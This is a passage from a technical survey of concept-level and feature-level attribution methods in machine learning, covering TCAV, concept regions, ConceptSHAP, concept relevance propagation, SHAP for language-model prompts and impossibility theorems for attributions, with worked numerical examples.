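Suppose a network scores a photograph as "zebra" from three concepts, with $b = 0$.

| Concept | Amount $u_i$ | Weight $w_i$ (the gradient) | Contribution $u_i w_i$ | RISE | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.85 | 0.42 |
| Mane | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.60 | 0.24 |
| Grass | 2 | −0.9 | −1.8 | −0.05 | 0.34 |

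Removing stripes lowers the score from 1.7 to −0.3, and removing the mane as well lowers it to −1.8. The gradient ranks the mane first because it doesn't account for how little mane there is, but removing the mane alone only lowers the score to 0.2. Sobol indices have no sign, so they rank grass second, even though removing grass after stripes raises the score from −0.3 to 1.5. TCAV does even worse here because the gradient at this layer is the same for every image, so every concept has a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1, and stripes and mane tie.

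*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that Sobol indices estimated concept importance better than TCAV in deletion and insertion tests on more than 100,000 images. That doesn't conflict with the theorem, because Sobol indices can improve on TCAV and still fall short of simpler methods at the last step.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests. The model at this layer is a sum, which leaves importance methods little room to differ. The tests also remove a concept by setting it to zero, as several of the winning methods do. Finally, the equation omits whatever $UV^\top$ fails to reconstruct, which could contribute substantially to the real score, since NMF's reconstruction error on ResNet50 was 0.57.

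The choice of layer also involves a trade-off. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, both concept extraction and importance scores generally improved towards the end of the network. But a classifier's last layers make the representations of all images in a class more similar, and *CRAFT* warns that this can merge distinct concepts. To separate them, it takes the 10% of crops where a confusing concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. The resulting sub-concepts are easier to recognise, but no theorem guarantees their importance scores.

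The framework scores each concept's importance for single images, which can reveal weaknesses that an average over the class would hide. For "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in about 90% of the images. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

### Are concepts directions?

TCAV, NMF and the completeness score all represent a concept as a direction in activation space. Yeh and colleagues' function $g$ can combine concepts in complicated ways, but each concept still enters $g$ as an inner product between the activations and a vector.

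In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue that nothing in training requires a network to represent a concept as a single direction, since it is trained on class labels and not concept labels. In their example, zebras' activations lie around the point $(1,1)$, tigers' around $(-1,-1)$, lions' around $(1,-1)$ and cows' around $(-1,1)$. A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, so the network can identify every class. But the striped animals occupy opposite corners, as in an XOR, so no straight line separates them from the plain ones. Striped and plain animals have distinct activations, yet no single direction corresponds to "more striped".

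"Concept Activation Regions: A Generalized Framework for Concept-Based Explanations" represents a concept by a region in a model's latent space, which may consist of several separate clusters. A support vector classifier with a radial kernel, which allows curved boundaries, learns the region from examples with and without the concept. TCAR, the counterpart of the TCAV score, is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region.

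The curved boundaries recognised concepts in new examples of handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird photographs more accurately than flat ones did. The advantage was larger in deeper layers, because earlier layers have more dimensions, which makes it easier for a flat boundary to separate two sets. Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of each class that shows the concept, according to human annotations. TCAR's correlation with that share was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. Among its errors, TCAV associated American crows with yellow wings.

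The comparison favours TCAR mainly because TCAR estimates how often the concept occurs in a class, while TCAV measures how the class score responds to it, rather than because of TCAR's curved boundaries. The TCAR formula doesn't use the part of the network that turns activations into a class score. If a network represented savannah grass clearly but didn't use it to compute the class score, grass could still have a TCAR score near 1 for zebras. Regions are better for determining whether a network represents a concept, but they don't show whether the concept affects the output.

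A direction in a network's activation space is sometimes enough to represent a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. The network wasn't given the grade from 1 to 5 that doctors derive from two test scores, but linear classifiers recovered the grades from its activations with 90–100% accuracy. Anyone using TCAV can easily check a classifier's accuracy on held-out examples, and a vector from a classifier that fails this check isn't worth interpreting.

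Even when a direction exists, it may not belong to only one concept. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) describes two ways this can happen. First, if the activations lie far from zero, the vectors from zero to any two concepts point almost the same way. Concepts centred on $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, for instance, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. This affects methods that use the centre of a cluster more than TCAV, whose classifier separates two sets of points and can place its boundary anywhere. The second problem is harder to avoid. If the activations form a long, thin cloud, unrelated concepts can lie towards the same end of it, and derivatives in their directions will be similar.

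Chen and colleagues' solution is to replace a standard normalisation layer in the network with a module that centres the activations at that layer, removes the correlations between them and rotates the result so that examples of each chosen concept score highly on that concept's axis. A pretrained network then needs at most one more pass through the training data to reach about its old accuracy.

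This method alters the network, which produces a different model, so a bank or hospital can't use it to explain a model already in use. The analyst must also choose the concepts before training, which Crabbé and van der Schaar consider unrealistic when nobody yet knows which ones matter. Finally, the method makes the axes perpendicular, whereas Kim and colleagues found that the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular.

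## How feature-level and concept-level attributions differ and connect

SHAP, TCAV and ConceptSHAP all return numbers that people read as importance, but the numbers measure different things and require different materials.

| | SHAP | TCAV | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives credit | Features | One concept vector at a time | Each concept vector in a set |
| What quantity is divided | One prediction, measured from the average prediction | None; the score is the share of a class's examples for which slightly more of the concept would raise the class score | The completeness score of the whole set |
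| Local or global | Local | Global, for one class | Global, for all classes or one |
| Who chooses the units | Whoever designed the model's inputs, though the analyst can group them | The analyst, by collecting examples | A discovery algorithm, after the analyst sets the number of concepts |
| Are the model's internals needed? | Not for Kernel SHAP | Yes, activations and gradients | Yes, activations and the layers that follow them |
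| Are labelled examples needed? | No, only background data | Yes, examples of the concept | Yes, with the true class but no concept labels |

### The same formula in different games

SHAP and ConceptSHAP both use the Shapley formula, but with different value functions. SHAP divides one prediction, such as the applicant's score of 0.68, while ConceptSHAP divides a completeness score that describes a whole dataset.

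Even SAGE, the more similar method, differs from ConceptSHAP in two ways. SAGE fills in the missing features and keeps the model fixed, while ConceptSHAP is defined using the best function $g$ for each group of concepts. ConceptSHAP also measures only whether the top label is correct. If adding a concept raises the probability of the correct label from 0.6 to 0.9, accuracy doesn't change, so the concept gets no credit for the increase.

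An experiment on film reviews shows how much the two kinds of quantity can differ. Yeh and colleagues trained a network to tell positive reviews from negative ones and extracted four concepts, each represented by the ten-word phrases closest to it. They then appended five of a concept's phrases to every test review and recorded the average score, which was 0.516 before the change.

| Concept | Frequent words in its phrases | ConceptSHAP | Average score after adding its phrases |
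|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, even, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | love, good, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfect, hilarious | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Concept 1 moved the score by 0.413 and concept 2 by 0.152, yet concept 2 has the higher ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps the network with mildly negative reviews, which are harder to classify. Concepts 1 and 2 lower the score, but all four ConceptSHAP values are positive because all four concepts improve accuracy. The ConceptSHAP column would therefore mislead someone who wants to know what pulled one review's score down.

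The four values add up to 0.90, which is 0.07 less than the completeness score of 0.97. An empty set of concepts with a score of 0.07 would account for the difference.

### Two models with the same SHAP values

SHAP values can also be identical for models that work differently. Suppose the bank awards points from three columns, each 0 or 1: a steady job ($x_1$), a clean repayment record ($x_2$) and some savings ($x_3$). One version of the model adds the columns up, and the other gives credit for the job and the record only when an applicant has both:

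$$f_{\text{add}} = 2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3, \qquad f_{\text{joint}} = 4x_1x_2 + x_3.$$

An applicant with all three scores 5 under either model. With a baseline of 0 for missing features, the groups are worth the following.

| Features present | Additive model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Job | 2 | 0 |
| Record | 2 | 0 |
| Savings | 1 | 1 |
| Job and record | 4 | 4 |
| Job and savings | 3 | 1 |
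| Record and savings | 3 | 1 |
| All three | 5 | 5 |

In the additive model, the job always adds 2. In the joint model, it adds 4 in the half of all feature orders where the record comes before it and 0 in the other half, which averages 2, so its SHAP value is the same. This also holds for the record, and savings add 1 in both models, so both models get SHAP values of 2 for the job, 2 for the record and 1 for savings.

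The difference matters to applicants. Losing her job would lower this applicant's score by 2 points under the additive model and 4 under the joint model. Someone with neither a job nor a clean record would gain 2 points by finding a job under the additive model, but nothing under the joint model.

Suppose an analyst inspects the joint model and finds an internal unit that computes $z = x_1x_2$. The unit is active only for people with both a job and a clean record, so the analyst might call it "reliable borrower". The score is $4z + x_3$, so attribution over the internal quantities gives 4 to $z$ and 1 to savings. Merging the job and record columns into one group would also give 4 and 1, but it would give the same values for the additive model. Finding $z$ also shows that the joint model computes a conjunction. The analyst can confirm this by setting $z$ to 0 and checking that the score falls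 to 1, and can check whether the same unit contributes to other applicants' scores.

Concept-level attribution is more sensitive than feature-level attribution to how a model is built. A different network could compute $a = (x_1+x_2)^2$ and $b = (x_1-x_2)^2$ and return $a - b + x_3$. Since $a - b = 4x_1x_2$, this network has the same outputs as the joint model for every input, and the same SHAP values. But none of its units represents "both", and $a$ is active even for an applicant with only one of the two features. Concept attributions would therefore differ between the two networks, as they should when the goal is to study the internal computation.

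Interaction values can separate the additive and joint models without opening either. They measure how much more two features add together than they add separately. For features $i$ and $j$ out of $n$, the Shapley interaction index is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr].$$

For the job and the record in the joint model, the bracket is $4 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 4$ without savings and $5 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 4$ with them, so the index is 4. In the additive model it is 0. Subtracting half of the interaction from each feature's attribution makes the job's own effect in the joint model $2 - 4/2 = 0$, which is correct because a job alone adds nothing to the output.

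With three or more interacting features, the analyst again has to choose a rule. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$, the index above gives each pair ½, while the Shapley-Taylor index, introduced in 2020, gives each pair ⅓ so that the pairs add up to the output. The number of interactions also grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have 190 pairs, but the 150,528 numbers in a small colour photograph have more than 11 billion, and a stripe involves many pixels at once. For images, finding a quantity inside the model that responds to stripes is far more practical than listing the interactions behind it.

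### When a feature is already a concept

In tabular data, a feature is often also a concept. An applicant understands what income is, so the SHAP value of an income column is already a concept-level attribution. This works only if the column captures the whole concept. If work experience is spread across columns for years in the job, previous employers and age, it has no SHAP value of its own, and analysts who add up the three columns' values are assuming something about how the columns combine.

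The prostate cancer model that Crabbé and van der Schaar studied falls between these cases. The cancer's grade was not one of its inputs, but the inputs did include the two Gleason scores used to determine the grade, which describe the tumour's appearance. SHAP would divide any effect of the grade between the two scores, even though a doctor thinks of the grade as a single concept.

### Grouping inputs

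The simplest way to move SHAP towards concepts is to let each on/off variable in the explanation model control several inputs. LIME does this with patches of an image, and PixelSHAP, a 2025 method, groups the pixels that belong to one object.

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, applied grouping to models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Each video frame was a player, as was each word, number or punctuation mark in the question and answers. They blacked out missing frames, replaced missing words with blank space, and divided the model's score for the correct answer among the players. Then they added up the magnitudes of the SHAP values separately for the video, the question and the answers.

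Whether a model appears to neglect video depends partly on whether the analyst adds or averages the attributions. For one older model, FrozenBiLM, on 50 questions about first-person videos, the video received 9% of the total attribution, the question 33% and the answers 58%. But the model saw only ten frames, and when Pollard and Wray averaged the attributions within each kind of input before comparing them, the video's share rose to 31%. In VideoLLaMA3, by contrast, which saw up to 180 frames, the video contributed strongly in total but each frame contributed little.

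Another choice is whether to group features before or after applying the Shapley formula. Take the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Each feature's SHAP value is ⅓, so the values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to ⅔. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are instead treated as a single player, that player and $x_3$ are interchangeable, so each gets ½. Pollard and Wray's shares add up the values of separate frames, so they may differ from the credit the whole video would get as a single player.

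Groups of features are also specific to one input. Frame 12 of one video may show something unrelated to frame 12 of another. An object's outline shows where the object is, but not whether the network responded to its colour, shape or texture.

### Which features make up a concept

Feature attribution can also explain a concept instead of a class. Crabbé and van der Schaar compute a concept density for each input, which is high when its activations lie near those of examples with the concept. With $N$ positive examples $p_n$, $N$ negative examples $q_n$, activations $h(\cdot)$ and a measure of closeness $\kappa$,

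$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa\bigl(h(x), h(p_n)\bigr) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa\bigl(h(x), h(q_n)\bigr).$$

A concept's score is a number computed from the input, so an attribution method can divide it among the input features just as it would divide a class score. For a zebra photograph, the attribution should highlight the animal's coat if the concept is stripes, and the ground if the concept is grass.

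The experiments used integrated gradients, not SHAP. On digits, heartbeats and birds, the correlation between the feature importance for a concept and the ordinary feature importance for the true class was below 0.25 in magnitude. Related concepts had correlated feature importance; for digits, the correlation between "loop" and "curvature" was 0.71. For the cancer model, the Gleason scores were the most important features for identifying the grades, as they should be.

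The low correlation with ordinary importance shows that the pixel map for stripes differs from the one for the zebra class, but not that either map is accurate. Like TCAR, a map for stripes also doesn't show whether stripes affect the class score, because the density doesn't depend on the layers that turn activations into that score.

To fill the gap, an explanation has to connect the features to the concept and the concept to the output. In the joint credit model, the internal quantity $z$ contributes 4, and the job and record are each responsible for half of $z$, so each gets 2. These two steps reproduce the SHAP values and also show the role of $z$. However, as the shortcut in Deep SHAP showed, multiplying attributions through intermediate steps can give different results from dividing the whole function at once.

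### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, join the two steps for image classifiers. They build on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and passes it back through the network. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and received a total input of $z_j$, of which $z_{ij}$ came from unit $i$, then unit $i$ receives

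$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

Repeating this down to the pixels gives one map that combines the contributions of all concepts. Concept relevance propagation stops at a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, and then continues down to the pixels. A channel is a set of units that look for the same pattern at different positions. The resulting map shows where in the image that channel's contribution came from.

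Suppose a small network gives a bird a class score of 5, to which a "dots" channel contributes 3 and a "red spot" channel contributes 2. The dots channel received 1 from pixel A and 2 from pixel B, and the red spot channel received 1 from each pixel.

| | Through dots | Through red spot | Pixel's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pixel B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Concept's total | 3 | 2 | 5 |

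An ordinary attribution map contains only the last column of the table, and a ranking of concepts contains only the last row. Concept relevance propagation provides the entries inside the table. It divides relevance in proportion to each input instead of averaging over orders, so the entries are not Shapley values, but the totals agree in the same way.

Achtibat and colleagues identify what a channel stands for by collecting the images where it was most relevant to the prediction, rather than those that activated it most. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted the head. The separate maps showed channels for a red spot and black eyes on the head and for dots on the body, with the dotted texture contributing most.

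An active channel can have positive, negative or no relevance to a prediction. In one network, four channels responded to buttons and keys. When the network classified a remote control, two channels for round buttons received positive relevance, one for keyboard layouts received negative relevance, and the fourth received none despite being active. For a laptop, the signs for the round-button and keyboard channels were almost reversed.

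A person still chooses the names by looking at a few example images, and a channel may represent more than one thing. Achtibat and colleagues found a channel that detected watermark lettering on photographs of safes. The same channel helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so the name "lettering" would not suit it in every class.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model removes the need to search for concepts by making every prediction pass through them. One layer holds a value for each named concept, and a final layer computes a weighted sum of those values for each class. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, studied a post-hoc version that requires less training. It takes a trained network, uses concept vectors to calculate the concept values, and trains only the final layer.

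A concept's contribution to the score is again its weight times its value, so the value alone does not measure the concept's importance. For example, if "black wing" has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 for some species, it contributes less to that species' score than "hooked beak" with a value of 0.3 and a weight of 2.

At this layer, SHAP values are concept attributions because the concepts are the inputs to a linear model. If the concepts are independent, SHAP differs from the plain product of weight and concept value only in measuring that value relative to the concept's average. If almost every bird in the data has black eyes, that concept may have a large product but a SHAP value near zero for those birds.

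Aysel and colleagues tested a post-hoc bottleneck on bird photographs covering 200 species and 112 concepts. They ranked the concepts for each photograph in three ways and checked against human annotations whether the top-ranked concept was present.

| Ranked by | Top concept present, all test images | Top concept present, correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 84.3% | 85.4% |
| Weight | 39.2% | 48.5% |
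| Weight × value | 49.3% | 55.4% |

The ranking by value looks best, but this shows only that the model detects its most obvious concept fairly well. The concept that contributed most to the prediction was absent from about half of the images. For an American Redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black.

Some of these cases may not be errors. Aysel and colleagues rank concepts by the size of the product of value and weight, and a negative value times a negative weight gives a positive contribution. The absence of a white throat can be a good reason to call a bird a Redstart, but their measure would count it as a failure. It is unclear how many of the missing concepts are of this kind, but a list that prints "white throat" without a sign will mislead readers either way.

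The result of their location test is harder to excuse. They marked the half of each image where the top contributing concept was most active, and it contained the centre of the relevant body part 59% of the time, compared with about 50% for a randomly placed half. Every bottleneck names its units after concepts, but this doesn't guarantee that a unit measures the concept it is named after.

### Shapley values for prompts

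A language model's features are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To explain a model's answer with SHAP, someone has to decide how to represent a prompt with missing tokens and replace the text output with a number, which the Shapley formula requires.

In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to name the most likely disease from a list of symptoms. The symptoms were the players, and the researchers removed a symptom by leaving it off the list. They converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measured its similarity to the original answer's vector. A symptom's value therefore measures how much it helps keep the answer the same, not its share of a disease's probability. An answer that names the same disease in different words may lose some similarity.

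Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and this breaks local accuracy. With two symptoms, the formula adds half the worth of the first symptom alone in one place and subtracts it in another. If the model gives two different answers to the same shortened prompt, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, these terms no longer cancel and the total is off by 0.1. Naudot and colleagues fix this by storing the first answer to each shortened prompt and reusing it. The values then add up, but they don't show how much the answers vary. Averaging several answers reduces the noise but doesn't make the totals match exactly.

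Reusing stored answers also saves money, since ten symptoms then need 1,024 calls to the model instead of 10,240. Naudot and colleagues also tried varying only three neighbouring symptoms at a time, which needs about 64 calls but gives up local accuracy and symmetry. Costs are higher for models that reason at length before they answer, and for those they suggest treating the steps of the written reasoning as players.

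Other methods assign credit to other units. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) describes TokenSHAP as crediting single tokens and SyntaxSHAP as crediting larger grammatical units. Its own method credits "influencing factors" behind a probability estimate, which are close to concepts. TokenShapley, despite its similar name, never removes anything from the prompt. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), it compares the activations for each generated token with those for the tokens in the context, and credits the closest matches. This measures similarity between activations, so the answer might not change if the credited tokens were deleted.

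Shapley values have a stronger theoretical basis when a language model returns a number, such as a prediction about a financial text. *Shapley in Context* (2026) shows that Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy a set of conditions drawn from financial expertise, but lists the computation they require as a notable limitation. According to *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), no well-founded theory of Shapley values is known for open-ended writing.

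### Internal features and attribution graphs

Token attributions can show that a word in the prompt mattered without showing what the model made of it. Researchers who want to know look for concepts in the activations, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list:

$$a = b + \sum_i u_i v_i + \epsilon.$$

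Each direction $v_i$ is an internal feature, $u_i$ is its strength, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is what the sum does not reproduce. Most strengths are zero for any given text. Fel and colleagues treat the technique as a way of factorising activations, like K-means, PCA and NMF, so the attribution methods they adapted for concepts apply here too.

Running the model again for every internal feature would be slow, so researchers often use a gradient-based shortcut called attribution patching. It multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to $u_i$ by a chosen change in $u_i$, such as setting it to zero. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses this method to find internal features that influence how language models handle grammar.

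The results estimate the effect of removing each internal feature, so they need not add up to the output. Suppose the output is $4u_1u_2$ and both strengths are 1. The gradient for each internal feature is 4, so each gets 4 and the total is 8, although the output is only 4. Both estimates are correct, because removing either feature alone would lower the output by 4. Shapley values would instead split the output, giving each feature 2. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examines the use of SHAP for this purpose.

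It is less certain whether the internal features are the right units. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that they are often meaningful but that the efficacy of sparse autoencoders remains debated. Its experiments use known concepts, each a particular word in a particular grammatical position. Ordinary sparse autoencoders matched these concepts less well than versions trained with the concept labels, which is unsurprising because ordinary training includes no information about which concepts a person has in mind. An attribution to an internal feature may therefore be accurate even if the feature is misnamed.

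A list of internal features doesn't show how they combine. Achtibat and colleagues drew small graphs of these combinations for image classifiers. In one, a channel for "animal on branch" drew its relevance from earlier channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which show how features combine when a language model processes a single prompt. The researchers replace parts of the model with layers of internal features that imitate those parts. The nodes of the graph are the tokens, the active internal features and the possible next tokens, and each arrow carries the direct effect of one node on another. The researchers hold the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, at the values they had for that prompt. The remaining effects between nodes then add up, much as SHAP values do.

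However, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to the source token. Extra nodes represent the part of the activations that the internal features don't reproduce, and the graph doesn't explain any effect that passes through those nodes. Inactive internal features don't appear, even when the model gave its answer because they were inactive. A zero baseline causes the same problem for absent concepts. Researchers also remove the weakest nodes and arrows to make the graph readable, and they name the remaining internal features by looking at the texts that activate them.

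## What has been proved about the limits of attributions

The uniqueness theorem for SHAP values only concerns how to divide a prediction among features. It does not justify inferring from a positive SHAP value for income that earning more would raise a rejected applicant's score, or from a value of zero that the model does not use that feature. Kumar and colleagues had a counterexample to the first inference by 2020, and later proofs show how general the problem is.

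### Inferring behaviour near one input

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output changes when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. She has two hypotheses, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". She sees only the attributions for this one input and uses some rule to convert them into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis.

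Specificity and sensitivity measure how good the user's rule is. Specificity is the probability that she keeps the first candidate when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects the first candidate when the second is true. Each is the worst case over all the models that fit the candidate assumed to be true. A user who ignores the attributions and rejects the first candidate with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1-\tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$. These add up to 1, so a useful rule needs a sum greater than 1.

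The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. One is local accuracy. The other is linearity, which here has a narrow meaning: if the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP with the marginal expectation has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild conditions on the model. There are also two assumptions:

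- The background data include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that follow either candidate inside the neighbourhood and are made of straight pieces outside it. Large enough neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, satisfy this.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, every rule satisfies

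$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1.$$

The proof works by changing the model far from the input. Suppose a score depends only on income, measured in tens of thousands of dollars. The applicant earns 5. Half the customers in the background data earn 5 and the other half 8. With a single feature, local accuracy alone determines the SHAP value, which is the applicant's score minus the average score. Here are three models, each made of straight lines between the incomes shown.

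| Model | Score at 4 | Score at 5 | Score at 6 | Score at 8 | Average score | SHAP value at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7 | −2 |

A small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B, but income has the same SHAP value in both. Models A and C treat her identically for any income between 4 and 6, yet their SHAP values for income have opposite signs. The score at 8 doesn't affect what a small raise would do, but it changes the average and therefore the SHAP value. Bilodeau and colleagues show that adjusting the model outside the neighbourhood can produce any attribution, whatever the model does inside it. For models with several features, they build such a function for each feature and add the functions together, and linearity keeps the attributions separate.

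A rule that is given +1 must therefore treat models A and B alike. If it rejects "rises" with probability $\tau$, it is correct for A with probability $1-\tau$ and for B with probability $\tau$, as a random guess would be.

### What the theorem spares

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that models trained on real data resemble A and B. That has to be tested by experiment. Bilodeau and colleagues do prove one average-case result, for the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the background values $X$ have a mean of 0 and the average of $X^n$ is between ½ and 1, the SHAP value and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these models. For example, with $n = 2$, $a = 1$ and an average $X^2$ of 0.6, the slope is +1 but the SHAP value is −0.6. The printed statement omits the condition that the mean is 0,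 and is false without it. For instance, if every background value is $\sqrt{0.6}$ and $n = 2$, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models.

This limit does not apply to linear models because they violate the second assumption. With independent features, the SHAP value is $w_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, so a user who knows the feature's average can recover the weight exactly by dividing by $x_j - E[X_j]$. Without that division, the sign of the SHAP value can mislead. If a model has a positive weight on income, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative SHAP value, but she would be wrong to conclude that earning less would raise her score. If her income is exactly average, the SHAP value is zero and the weight cannot be recovered from it.

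The theorem also assumes that the user has attributions for only one input. In the example, the SHAP values at incomes of 4 and 6 are 0 and +2 for model A, and +2 and 0 for model B. A plot of SHAP values for many incomes would show this difference. But such a plot works because it contains the model's scores at several nearby points, and the user could have asked for those scores directly.

For very small changes to the input, the gradient correctly describes how the output changes, since it is by definition the output's rate of change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the gradient has perfect specificity and sensitivity in a small enough neighbourhood, while locally accurate and linear methods can still do no better than guessing there. They leave the conditional version of SHAP to future work, but expect a similar result.

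A gradient that succeeds at one task can still be uninformative by another standard. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that the user still considers plausible. By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Both results depend on how much the user already knows about the model. For example, a bank that has forced its model never to lower a score when income rises has ruled out model B before computing any attribution.

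Some practitioners doubt that such failures matter much. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* reports that permutation importance, SHAP and plots of average effects usually gave a coherent picture of a model, though it describes its evidence as anecdotal. Such agreement is somewhat reassuring, but these methods mostly summarise a model over a whole dataset, so their agreement doesn't establish what a small change would do to one applicant's score.

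### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then scoring altered copies of the input. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and that the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of the feature. If the output changes by $\varepsilon$ at some point, it must also change by a smaller amount at every point closer than $\varepsilon/L$ to it. A random query therefore has a reasonable chance of landing where the change is visible. With $n$ random queries, the test never reports a change where there is none, and the paper gives its sensitivity as

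$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

The factor of 2 counts the distance $\varepsilon/L$ on both sides of the point. When the largest change occurs at the edge of the range, only one side is available, so the factor overstates the guaranteed sensitivity. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a user needs 11 queries instead of 5 for 90% sensitivity on one feature. That is still far fewer than the roughly 100,000 rows that one Kernel SHAP explanation can require.

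The number of queries rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features and the same $L$, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000. Without the factor of 2, the worst case needs about 22 million. The user also has to know $L$, which is hard to establish for a large network. Direct queries therefore work well for a narrow question, such as whether a particular applicant's score depends on her postcode, but poorly for finding an unknown combination of pixels.

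Bilodeau and colleagues also criticise a study of cancer trials for concluding from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case if a criterion is either applied or dropped, because the proof applies only to features with more than a few possible values. But the inference isn't safe for yes-or-no features either.

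### A zero for the only feature that matters

The smallest counterexample, from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), is a model with two binary features. It returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it returns −½ if $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 if $x_2 = 1$. The input to explain is $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. Changing only $x_2$ leaves the output at 1, while changing only $x_1$ raises it to 3/2.

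If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is ¾. Knowing that $x_1 = 1$ makes the expected output 1, and knowing that $x_2 = 1$ makes it $(1 + \tfrac{3}{2})/2 = \tfrac{5}{4}$. The SHAP values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{5}{4}\right) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{5}{4} - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

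The only feature that can change the output by itself gets zero credit, and the other feature gets all of it. Conditional and marginal expectations give the same result because the features are independent. A fixed baseline of $(0,0)$ gives ½ to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, which preserves their order.

The SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero because two effects cancel. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that a SHAP value is a weighted sum of the terms in a functional ANOVA, a standard way to split a function into the effects of single features and of their combinations. In this example, $x_1$ has an effect of +¼ alone and $x_2$ has an effect of +½. Their interaction is −½, which SHAP divides equally between them, so $x_1$ gets $\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4} = 0$. Reporting the interaction as well would have shown that $x_1$ matters.

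*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces the outputs at $x_1 = 0$ with $1 - 6\alpha$ and $1 + 2\alpha$. For any $\alpha$ other than 0, $x_1$ then gets zero and $x_2$ gets $\alpha$, so $x_2$ can have a SHAP value of any size and either sign even though it cannot change the output alone. As in the impossibility theorem, outputs at other inputs determine the averages and therefore the attributions.

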